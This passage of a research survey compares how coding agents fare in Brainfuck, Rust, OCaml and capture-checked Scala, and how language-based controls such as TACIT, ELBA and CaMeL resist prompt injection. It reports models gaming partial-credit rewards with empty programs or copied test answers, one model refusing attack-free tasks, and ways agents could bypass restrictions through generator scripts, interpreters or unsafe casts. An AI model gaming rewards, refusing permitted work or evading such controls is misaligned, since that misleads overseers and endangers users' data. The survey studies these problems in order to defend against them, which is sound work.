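Opus 4.6 arrived at this method without prompting. It wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem asks for the sum of two integers, which may be negative or too large for one cell. Opus's 1,884-byte handwritten attempt failed, so it wrote a Python library that allocates cells, copies values between them and stores each decimal digit separately. The library produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test. Opus used the library for later problems, and when a program failed, it could correct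 the Python and regenerate the Brainfuck.

When Sharma and colleagues barred the two strongest agents from using Python programs to generate Brainfuck and made them write it directly, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Python was not essential. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 and 79.

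The ban also removed the agents' shell, which they could have used for other purposes, such as checking calculations, so some of the fall may come from losing the shell. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most 5 Brainfuck problems without an agent's tools, 29 as an agent writing Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent allowed to use generators. Generators and the shell together account for roughly two-thirds of that gain.

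Weaker agents did not lack the idea so much as the ability to carry it out. The researchers gave three of them written advice based on Opus's work, which told them to build a generator and explained how to organise it. In a second experiment they added working code from the strong agents. For Brainfuck, this was a library for building programs, without any solutions to the benchmark problems. The number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, was:

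| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet matched Opus. This is encouraging for restricted languages because a strong model or a human expert could write such a library once for many cheaper agents to use. But the benefit may be smaller for Rust, Scala and Dafny. These languages already have named variables and functions, so a generator would have less bookkeeping to handle. They are also much easier to write directly than Brainfuck, so agents have less lost capability to recover.

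### Whether generated code is still restricted

Metaprogramming also raises a doubt about safety. An agent that writes Python to generate Scala is still writing Python, so the Scala compiler may not restrict the agent.

A restricted language still constrains the final program when a model uses a script in another language to generate it. A type checker or verifier examines the program's text, so the result does not depend on how the model produced that text. If a Python script prints a Scala program and the compiler accepts it, the program satisfies the same rules as one the model wrote line by line.

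If the Python script that generates the Scala code can access the user's files and network, it can delete those files or send them elsewhere before it prints any Scala. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, agents ran their generators freely in the workspace, and the tests examined only the finished programs. This is fine for a benchmark, but it would let a deployed agent bypass the language restriction completely.

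Developers could close this gap by running generators in a sandbox that has no network connection and none of the user's data, and that lets out only text. The generators should lose little capability, since they only have to produce text. Keeping private data out matters as much as cutting off the network, because a generator that could read a private file might copy a password from it into the Scala program as ordinary text. The compiler can track data that a program reads from a protected source, but it can't detect that text already in the source code is secret.

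In a harder case, an agent could use the restricted language to write an interpreter for a permissive one, then do its real work in the permissive language. Limits on effects would still hold, because an interpreter without permission to use the network cannot give that permission to the programs it runs. A proof might not be enough, because showing that the interpreter follows its language's rules would not show that those programs do what the user wants. Proofs and human review therefore have to cover the task itself. Few people would want to read 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck to check that it adds two numbers, so a reviewer would have to read the program that generated it instead.

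Telling an agent to use a language is also less reliable than enforcing its use. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines 34 chess engines that coding agents built in languages from Python to COBOL. One agent, Codex, was told to write an engine in pure Brainfuck, but the result only partly met that requirement. A harness that ran only Brainfuck would have enforced it.

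### Reinforcement learning for rare languages

The methods that worked on Gleam and MoonBit need existing code to learn from. *Reinforcement learning* needs much less, because the model learns from its own attempts. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues designed a version that works for almost any language. Their exercises specify only what a program should read and print, so the same tests can check a solution in Fortran or OCaml. Adding a language takes a configuration file of four or five lines that specifies how to compile and run a program. For OCaml and Fortran, they also used another model to help write advice on common mistakes, and each language took about an hour to set up.

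For each problem, the model being trained writes 32 programs. A program receives a reward R of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, then compares each program with the rest of its group:

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Training makes programs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one program in 32 works, its A is about 5.6 and each failure's is about −0.2, so a rare success strongly influences training. If all 32 fail, every program gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

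This means the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, but learning could start from an accuracy of just 0.09%. At that rate, one pass through the 5,369 problems in the main training set would produce about 150 working programs in more than 170,000 attempts. Qwen 2.5 Coder's accuracy on the hard Gleam problems is already higher, at 0.4%, so the method might well work there too.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues applied it to Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Qwen 3 4B, which has four billion weights, came to rival open models with 16 to 70 billion in these languages. The researchers also tried giving partial credit, for example to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output. Models were then very likely to exploit this by submitting empty programs or copying in the answers to the public tests. The exercises are short and self-contained, so the results do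 not show how well the skill carries over to an agent working on a large project.

Teaching a model a rare language this way would add only a little to a large AI developer's existing work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training on automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant approach to post-training. In Dafny or Verus, the verifier could provide the reward, given a good specification. Developers ignore Brainfuck because nobody would pay for a model that writes it, but they would have a commercial reason to train for a restricted language if customers or regulators required agents to use it. Much of the loss from scarcity would then probably disappear.

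More recent evidence suggests that rarity is already less of a barrier for the best agents, although these studies all tested models older than the strongest ones of December 2026. The chess study found working engines in every category of language it covered, including the proof languages Lean and Rocq. But a collection of finished engines doesn't show how often agents failed or how much more the rare languages cost. *LoLBench* (2026), a September benchmark of large software changes, found that 28 agents did better in Python, C/C++ and Rust than in Java, Go and TypeScript, although GitHub has roughly 18 times as many Java repositories as Rust ones. The tasks differed by language, however, so the ranking is weak evidence.

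## Strict compilers: what Rust and similar languages cost

Rust is a good language for studying strictness because its compiler enforces rules that few other widely used languages have, so the effects should be easy to see. Models also have enough Rust to train on. One large public collection of training code holds about 12 gigabytes of it, which is far less than the collection's Python but enough for a good model to learn the language.

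### Ownership and borrowing

A program has to release memory when it no longer needs it. In C, the programmer does this by hand, and a mistake can crash the program or let an attacker in. Python's garbage collector finds unused memory and releases it while the program runs. Rust's compiler instead works out in advance where to release each piece of memory, which it can do only if the program follows certain rules.

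The first rule is that every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. Rust releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Assigning a piece of text to a second variable moves the ownership, so the compiler rejects this program:

```rust
fn main() {
    let draft = String::from("Dear customer");
    let sent = draft;
    println!("{draft} {sent}");
}
```

The third line makes `sent` the owner, and the fourth line then tries to use `draft`, which no longer owns anything. The same steps in Python would run without trouble. In Rust, two owners would mean releasing the same memory twice. The repair takes one character:

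```rust
    let sent = &draft;
```

The `&` makes `sent` a *reference*, which borrows the text without owning it. Under a second rule, a borrowed value can have either many references that only read it or a single one that can change it at any moment. A program therefore cannot keep a reference to the first item of a list while it adds items to the end. Adding an item may move the whole list to a new place in memory, and the reference would then point to memory the program had already released.

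An agent could also fix the example by writing `draft.clone()`, which copies the text. Copying everything is an easy way to make code compile, but the program then uses more time and memory than it needs.

### More rejected drafts, better error messages

These rules make the compiler reject more drafts, some of which would have worked, but its error messages are precise. In the example above, the message marks the line that moved the text and the line that used it afterwards, and suggests making a copy.

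Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, measured the first effect on 1,651 programming-contest problems. These are the results for one of their older open models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, writing programs without any feedback:

| Outcome | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 31% |
| Wrong answer | 34% | 26% |
| Too slow | 14% | 8% |
| Crashed | 11% | 11% |
| Did not compile | 0% | 24% |

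The compiler rejected 24% of the Rust programs, but the share of correct programs fell by only 10 percentage points. Wrong answers and slow programs also became less common, which suggests that more than half of the rejected programs would have failed anyway. All six models did worst in Rust, and the gap was wider for the small models.

An agent can read the compiler's messages and try again. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested how much this helps by giving 16 models a C compiler. Each model wrote programs for 699 tasks, and whenever a program failed to compile, the model received the error message and revised its code, for up to five rounds in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B went from 92.0% to 99.9%, and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B went from 18.0% to 97.4%.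 Nearly all the models had produced at least 92% of their eventual successes by the third round.

Clear compiler messages made the most difference. Undefined-function errors fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, because the compiler named the function or the line at fault. The number of programs written in the wrong language fell by only 44%. A C compiler given Python code reports a long list of syntax errors, none of which identifies the real mistake.

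However, a program can compile and still not work. Kjellberg and colleagues checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models, or 48 programs written with compiler feedback and 48 without. Feedback raised the number of correct programs from 12 to 16 and the number of partly correct ones from 10 to 18, so most of the repaired programs did only part of the job. This is unsurprising, since the procedure stopped as soon as a program compiled. Nogueira and colleagues also told their models when a program failed its tests, and two rounds of this fuller feedback consistently produced more correct programs. A strict compiler is therefore most useful to an agent that can also run tests.

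### Rust in large projects

Contest problems fit in one file, whereas most professional work means changing a large existing program. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rust-SWE-bench, a set of 500 real issues from 34 popular Rust projects, and tests four standard agents on it, each with four models from late 2024 and early 2025. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 106 issues (21.2%). The second-best agent, SWE-agent, resolved 15.0% with the same model.

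OpenHands scored 49 points lower on the Rust tasks than the 70.4% it had reached on SWE-bench Verified, the Python benchmark. The gap may not be due to Rust alone, because the Rust tasks are much larger. The average human fix changes 140 lines in 10 files, compared with 14 lines in one or two files for the Python tasks. A few enormous fixes raise the Rust average, but even the median Rust fix changes about 40 lines.

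The compiler errors give a better idea of what Rust itself contributed. OpenHands ran into about three per task. Xiang and colleagues sorted the errors into two main groups:

- 43.7% came from misunderstanding how the project was organised. The agent used a name that did not exist, or imported something from the wrong place.
- 32.6% came from Rust's types and *traits*. A trait is a set of operations that a type promises to support, such as comparison or printing, and the agents often called an operation that the type did not have.

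Errors in the first group would also break a Python program, but only when the faulty line ran. Most errors in the second group would too, because Python also fails when a program calls an operation that does not exist. Rust's ownership rules were clearly not the main obstacle, since none of the 13 most common error codes, which cover 84% of all errors, concerns ownership or borrowing. These counts somewhat understate the rules' role, because the compiler checks borrowing only after it has resolved every name and type, so an unresolved import can hide a borrowing error until the agent fixes the import.

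A larger obstacle was reproducing the reported problem. Even the best combination reproduced only 55.5% of the issues, and when the researchers disabled this step, it resolved 42% fewer issues. In about half of the failed reproductions, the agent had misconfigured the project's dependencies, the outside code the project needs. In about another third, it wrote a test that did not trigger the problem. Only 12% failed because the test would not compile.

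Xiang and colleagues built an agent, RustForger, to deal with this. It creates a small separate project for each test, which avoids the original project's complicated build settings. It can also record which functions ran and what values they received and returned. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, RustForger resolved 28.6% of the issues at an average cost of $3.00 each, compared with 21.2% at $3.81 for OpenHands. With the cheaper o4-mini, it resolved 16.4%, twice as many as any standard agent using that model. Better tools recovered a good deal of capability without relaxing Rust's rules.

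Agents also struggle with very large changes in other languages. In *LoLBench*, they had to implement long design proposals in very large programs written in eight languages, and the best of the 28 agents completed only 14% of the tasks. The largest failures occurred when agents did not find all the code that needed to change. When the researchers gave three of the agents a list of the relevant files and a description of the interfaces, the share of tasks they completed rose by 16 to 22 percentage points.

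Neither benchmark shows how much of the difficulty comes from the language. Rust-SWE-bench has only Rust tasks, and *LoLBench* has different tasks for each language. *LoLBench*'s 100 tasks come from 29 systems, so a typical language has about a dozen tasks from three or four systems. A few unusually difficult tasks could therefore lower that language's score. To isolate the language's effect, researchers would need the same large program in two languages, and such pairs are rare.

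### The same problems in twelve languages

Small problems are easier to match. Ivanova and colleagues gave 24 open models identical contest problems in twelve languages. Each model had one attempt per problem, without a compiler, and the researchers averaged the scores over ten runs. The scores of the three strongest models, and of one that answers without a long reasoning stage, include:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Ruby | Rust | Scala |
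|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 36.6% | 31.1% | 35.3% | 25.8% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 20.2% |

Compile-time type checking did not lower the scores of the three strongest models, which did as well in C++ and Java as in Python, within two points. In Rust, two of them scored the same or slightly lower, but the third, Qwen3-235B, dropped 26 points. Its gap was just as large on the full set of 1,055 problems (85.6% in Python, 58.8% in Rust), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

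Strictness is a poor explanation for Qwen's loss in Rust, because Qwen did almost as badly in Ruby, which checks no types before a program runs. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that developers mostly use Python problems to train models to reason. That would explain why the size of the loss depends so much on the model, and it would mean that developers could fix the loss with more varied training.

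Strictness changes how models fail. Programs in compiled languages had many more compiler and type errors than Python programs. But wrong answers were the most common failure almost everywhere, and compilers catch few of those.

Scala had the lowest average of the twelve languages, below 29%, compared with 48% for Python. This may be weak evidence against making agents write Scala, because the study lists its compiler as Scala 2.11.8, a 2016 version that rejects newer features models have probably learned. A model with a single attempt has no way to know the version is old, but an agent with a compiler would find out from the first error message.

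### Tokens, time and money

Agents normally have a compiler, and then a strict language mainly makes them do more work. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five recent models on the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which is strict and fairly rare. Each agent could see all the tests and run them as it worked, and had at most 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Accuracy hardly changed with the language, except that the small model Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

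The number of tokens that the models wrote did change. Since hard problems use many more tokens than easy ones, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline, so that the ratios compare languages on the same problem. Relative to Python, the three open models used:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
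| GLM-5.2 | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |

Gemma's differences for Java and Rust could be due to chance. OCaml cost significantly more for all five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ratios from 1.28 to 1.69.

Wu and colleagues also ran every intermediate draft to see what the models used their tokens for. Qwen typically took one turn to write its first correct solution in Python, three in Rust and six in OCaml. Bug fixes made up 36% of its steps in OCaml, 15% in Rust and 14% in Python. Gemma often got stuck in OCaml, and 92% of its failed drafts at those points did not compile. On one problem, its algorithm was right from the start, but it wrote 14 drafts, several of them identical to earlier ones, before it identified the type error.

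Better knowledge of the language would have prevented most of this waste. Rust's compiler is at least as strict as OCaml's, yet the two languages were equally expensive only for GLM-5.2. OCaml's extra cost for the other models therefore probably comes from its rarity, which makes it harder to write code that a strict compiler accepts.

These ratios may also understate how much capability agents would lose if they could use only the restricted language. The agents had a shell and sometimes worked in Python first. On one Rust problem, GLM-5.2 spent 11 turns testing its ideas in Python and then wrote a Rust solution that worked immediately. It could not have done this in a harness that ran only Rust.

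For money and time, the most useful figures come from a March 2026 experiment by Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, built a simplified version of the version-control program Git in 13 languages, with 20 runs for each. In the first phase it wrote four commands, and in the second it added four more. These are some of the averages:

| Language | Cost | Cost relative to Python | Time |
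|---|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | 1.0× | 75 s |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 1.0× | 81 s |
| Go | $0.50 | 1.3× | 102 s |
| Rust | $0.54 | 1.4× | 114 s |
| Python with strict type checking | $0.57 | 1.5× | 125 s |
| Lua | $0.58 | 1.5× | 144 s |
| OCaml | $0.58 | 1.5× | 128 s |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 1.6× | 133 s |
| Haskell | $0.74 | 1.9× | 174 s |
| C | $0.74 | 1.9× | 156 s |

Only three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell, so the ratios are fair estimates of the cost multiple. Three failures are too few to draw conclusions about reliability.

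Some pairs of rows nearly isolate the effect of types. Adding a type checker to Python multiplied the cost by 1.5, and TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types, cost 1.6 times as much as JavaScript. Ruby with Steep, a little-known type checker, cost 2.3 times as much as plain Ruby. Endoh suggests that the model's unfamiliarity with Steep partly explains this larger increase.

Agents lost slightly less capability in Rust than in type-checked Python, so Rust's ownership rules caused no visible loss beyond that of types in general. Agents lost more in Lua than in Rust, although Lua has no type checker, which is another sign that strictness is only one of several factors.

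Part of the overhead occurs only once, at the start of a project. Rust and TypeScript need configuration files, while a Python program of this size needs only one file. TypeScript took 1.9 times as long as JavaScript in the first phase but only 1.4 times as long in the second. Type-checked Python's relative time did not fall, so some of the overhead of types recurs with every change.

Endoh helps develop Ruby and mentions this as a possible bias. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Endoh accepts that types may be worthwhile in larger ones. Both studies also used models that are no longer the strongest, so the multiples may have shrunk since.

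### Checking types while the model writes

If rejected drafts are the main problem, one remedy is to stop the model from writing them. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one. In *type-constrained decoding*, a filter checks each chosen token. If the filter finds no way to complete the program with types that fit, it discards the token and the model chooses another.

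*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced the method for TypeScript, where 94% of the compile errors in the models' programs were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The filter cut compile errors by more than half. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 50% of the problems would solve about 52% or 53% with the filter.

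*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger retest of the same six models, with ten runs for each setting, and found that the method did harm. The models produced more correct programs without the filter in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the filter and 72.3% with it. Its programs even compiled less often with the filter, at 90.9% compared with 98.1%.

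The filter fails because it is *incomplete*: it rejects some valid programs, such as those that use programmer-defined types or call functions defined later in the file. If the model starts a solution by calling a helper function it has not yet written, the filter rejects the function's name, even though TypeScript allows the call. The model then has to continue with code to which it assigned a low probability, and it may produce rambling output until it runs out of time or tokens. The resulting unfinished program is unusable, even though the filter almost never let through a finished program with a type error.

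Biagiola and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to train the models on code that the filter accepts, which cut timeouts by 53% to 73% and narrowed the gap between results with and without the filter. The second is to use a complete filter. The one they built, which checks only syntax, improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion weights and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they made that filter incomplete, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

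A restricted language can cause similar trouble if it bans constructions that models habitually use. But an ordinary compiler causes less trouble than a filter, because the model can finish its draft, read all the errors and then reorganise the program. Checking whole drafts therefore seems safer for agents that can revise their work, until someone builds a complete type filter for a full language.

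### When strictness helps and when it hurts

Programmers disagree about whether strict languages suit agents. The ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* argues that if people no longer read the code, they should at least be able to verify it, so an agent's language should have as many built-in checks as possible, even ones human programmers would find inconvenient. Endoh replies to this kind of argument that type errors are among the easiest to find and fix, so an agent that often made them would also make logical errors, which types do not catch. Doubling the wait for each change also interrupts the person giving the instructions.

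The measurements support Endoh on cost, at least for small programs with good tests. A capable agent that can run the compiler succeeds about as often in Rust as in Python, but spends between 1.1 and 1.6 times as much. The loss is much greater when a weak model gets a single attempt, or when the language is rare as well as strict.

The case for strict compilers is strongest when tests cover little of the program. A type error in untested Python code stays until a user finds it, but a Rust program with the same error will not compile. This benefit could easily be worth an extra 20 or 50 cents, but none of these experiments measured it, because they all stopped counting errors once the tests had passed. A useful experiment would have agents build the same program in both languages, preferably with several rounds of changes, and would then use new tests to look for the remaining bugs. Types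 may also help an agent navigate a large project, though no one has tested this with matched tasks.

The answer also depends on which language Rust would replace. Python's garbage collector already prevents most of the memory errors that Rust's ownership rules target, so an agent that moves from Python to Rust must follow those rules for little extra memory safety. The developer mainly gains type checking, faster programs and safer use of several threads, as well as the option of adding proofs with Verus. Moving from C to Rust, as companies do to eliminate memory errors, is much more worthwhile. In Endoh's experiment, the agent also spent 27% less in Rust than in C.

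## Languages that limit what a program may do: capture-checked Scala

Scala 3 with capture checking limits what a program may do to the outside world, which matters more for most agents than the memory protection Rust's rules provide. Odersky and colleagues found "no significant loss in task performance" when agents wrote in it, but they mostly tested them on tasks that involved little that the rules forbade. In comparable systems with rules that forbade more, agents' task completion rates were 23 to 33 percentage points lower.

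### Using a secret without sending it

Under capture checking, a program can write to a file only if it holds that file's permission object. The permission objects that a value can use form its *capture set*, which the compiler records in the value's type. For example, a function of type `String -> Int` turns text into a whole number and is *pure*, meaning it can use no permission objects. A function of type `String ->{report} Unit` takes text, can use the object `report`, and returns nothing.

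This program, in the style of TACIT's library, tries to do two things with a secret key:

```scala
requestFileSystem("project") {
  val report = access("project/report.txt")
  val key = readClassified("project/secrets/key.txt")

  val length = key.map(k => k.length)         // accepted
  val leak   = key.map(k => report.write(k))  // rejected
}
```

The first line requests access to one directory for the length of the block. The next line obtains the permission object for a report file. The third reads the key, which arrives in a sealed container of type `Classified[String]`. The agent has no way to take the text out. It can only call `map`, which applies a function to the contents and seals the result in a new container. The library defines `map` like this:

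```scala
def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. Counting the characters of the key is pure, so the compiler accepts it. The function in the last line uses `report`, so its type is `String ->{report} Unit`. The compiler gives an error saying that `report` cannot flow into an empty capture set and rejects the whole program, so none of it runs.

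This property is called *local purity*. Only the functions that handle the secret are barred from writing to the report or sending messages. A sandbox could only allow or forbid writing to `report.txt` for the entire program.

The compiler also prevents a program from keeping a permission after the block ends. If the block returned a function that opens files, the function's type would have to mention the file-system object. The compiler would reject this because that object is valid only inside the block.

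The agent's model may run on a company's servers, so it must not see the secret either. If the agent prints a sealed value, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. To summarise a secret document, the agent passes the sealed document to a second model that the user trusts and receives a sealed summary.

### What safe mode forbids

Safe mode closes the escape hatches that would let agent-written code hide a permission object from the compiler:

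| Safe mode forbids | What a program could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Unchecked type casts and pattern matches | Relabel a function that writes files as a pure one |
| The `caps.unsafe` module | Use functions that exist to bypass capture checking |
| `@unchecked` annotations | Switch off a compiler check locally |
| Runtime reflection | Find and call functions by name, which the compiler cannot follow |
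| Compiling without capture checking, null checking or tracking of changes to data | Hide a permission or a side effect from the compiler |
| Global objects and functions that are not themselves safe | Call a library function that prints or writes to disk although its type shows no such effect |

An exception, an error that interrupts a running program, could carry information out of a sealed computation. Safe mode still allows exceptions. Banning them would be impractical because dividing by zero or running out of memory also raises one. TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can then seal.

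Library authors sometimes need the banned features, for example to store earlier results in a hidden cache. They can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe. The guarantee therefore depends on someone checking that code by hand or proving it safe.

### TACIT's results

In TACIT, the agent sends short Scala programs to a server, which compiles them in safe mode and runs those that compile. With secrets sealed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 revealed none in 131 trials each, which included planted instructions and direct requests for the secrets. When the secrets were ordinary text, Sonnet revealed some in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

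To measure capability, Odersky and colleagues used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. They ran every task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times with Scala:

| Model and domain | Tool calls | Scala | Change in points | Scala programs needing a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | +1.4 | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | +3.7 | 0.3% |
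| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | +2.6 | 1.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | +2.4 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | +0.8 | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | +0.9 | 1.6% |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but Scala did better in all six comparisons. Retries added little overhead, because a program that failed to compile needed 1.1 to 1.4 further attempts on average, and compiling took less than a second.

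On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5's drop from 43.3% to 41.7% was too small to distinguish from chance.

The models learned to write capture-checked Scala from a system prompt, even though capture checking is experimental and they can have seen very little code that uses it. The programs were short and repetitive, which surely helped.

### Why tool calls are a poor baseline

The results do not show how much capability agents lose because of the restriction, because the baseline agents did not write code. An agent that switches from tool calls to Scala becomes restricted, but it also gains loops, variables and the ability to combine several steps. Patel and colleagues found that most models did at least as well writing Python as issuing tool calls. If writing code added 6 points in τ²-bench and the restriction removed 4 (both numbers are invented), the net gain would be 2 points, which is about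 what Odersky and colleagues found.

The restriction also constrained agents little in τ²-bench. The airline function `cancelReservation` takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. No function in the published list for the two domains requires a permission object or returns a sealed value, so an agent can cancel any reservation at any time, just as it could with tool calls. The recurring compiler errors in these runs were also ordinary. Agents forgot that a value might be missing, or wrote a price such as `$50` in a string where Scala reads the dollar sign as the start of a variable name.

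The rules applied to more actions in SWE-bench Lite, because the agent needed permission to open files and run commands. But the agent used Scala only for short scripts that searched and edited Python files, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could build or maintain a large program in capture-checked Scala.

A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks in four settings, with the same typed results from every tool:

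| Setting | How the agent acts | Limits on effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tool calls | Off |
| B | Python programs | Off |
| C | Scala programs | Off |
| D | Scala programs | On |

The difference between A and B would show the benefit of writing code. The difference between B and C would show how much capability agents lose by using a stricter and less familiar language, and the difference between C and D would show how much they lose when effects are limited. The tasks would need to mix private data with outside communication, because otherwise C and D would hardly differ.

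### The same language with the rules on and off

Odersky and colleagues' leak tests come close to comparing C with D, because the agent worked in Scala whether or not the secrets were sealed. The tests included 12 useful tasks, some of which needed secret data, such as summarising a confidential incident report. The researchers ran each task with ten different planted instructions. Sonnet completed 99.2% of these trials with sealed secrets and 83.3% with unsealed ones. MiniMax completed 90.0% with sealed secrets and 88.3% with unsealed ones.

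Sealing therefore did not reduce the agents' performance in these tests. Sonnet's improvement may be misleading, since Odersky and colleagues suggest that when the secrets were unsealed, it sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction or ran out of time. The tests also covered only 12 distinct tasks, which the researchers designed for their own interface.

A similar system in Haskell lost much more. In Haskell, a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside itself, so a developer can demand code whose type allows only chosen effects. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, describe a system called ELBA that works this way. They tested it on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal errands in which some of the data contains hostile instructions. Their main rule was that an agent that has read data from some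 source may afterwards do only what that source could be trusted to do. To test the rule under the worst conditions, they forced the agent to obey the hostile instructions it read. These are the shares of 735 trials in which the agent still completed the user's task:

| Model | Rules off | Rules on | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.2% | 47.8% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.8% | 42.4% | 33.3 |
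| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 46.0% | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.2% | 40.0% | 27.2 |

In return, the rules blocked every attack. But they also reduced the number of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that without attacks, the same system, which it calls TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with the rules off and 8 with them on.

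Much of this loss comes from the policy and would occur in any language. If a rule forbids an agent to act on text from an untrusted web page, the agent cannot follow a user's request to message someone at an address on that page. The type system only enforces the rule. The capability loss from limiting effects depends heavily on which effects the developer forbids, so a loss measured under a lenient policy does little to predict the loss under a strict one.

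### CaMeL: Python tracked while it runs

CaMeL (2025) enforces similar rules without a type checker. A planner model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a subset of Python that doesn't allow it to define functions. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. If the program must interpret outside text, for example to find a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the labels against a policy.

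The planner never reads the outside text, so hostile instructions in it cannot change the plan. But the agent also can't change its plan when it learns something useful. For example, if a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner has to write the program without knowing what is on the list.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) include a comparison with an undefended agent, which the TACIT experiments lack. They used systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others, and they switched off CaMeL's policy checks. Their first benchmark has 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding which sensors on a cooling unit could reveal an overheating compressor. The second has AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks.

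| Model | Industrial tasks, undefended | Industrial tasks, CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, undefended | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The average loss was 22 points on the industrial tasks and 24 on the AgentDojo tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses for more capable models. GPT-5.5 fits this trend well, and its loss on the industrial tasks is small enough that it could be due to chance. Fable 5 fits less well, since it lost 21 points on the industrial tasks, more than the much older GPT-4.1 did. Its AgentDojo scores were low because it often refused the tasks, although they contained no attacks. It may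 have refused because the environment resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before it saw the data. Sometimes a helper agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. The planner also had to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added this information to every tool description. These losses come from CaMeL's design, which separates planning from reading. TACIT and ELBA let the agent read ordinary results between programs, so they should avoid some of them.

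*SecureClaw* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Its defence keeps the usual cycle of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. When there were no attacks, it completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29.

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks lowers scores further. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. GPT-5.2's score fell from 66.7% without the checks to 37.5% with them, and MiMo-v2.5's fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. With so few tasks, each figure could be off by more than 20 points, but the drops are about as large as the one in Haskell.

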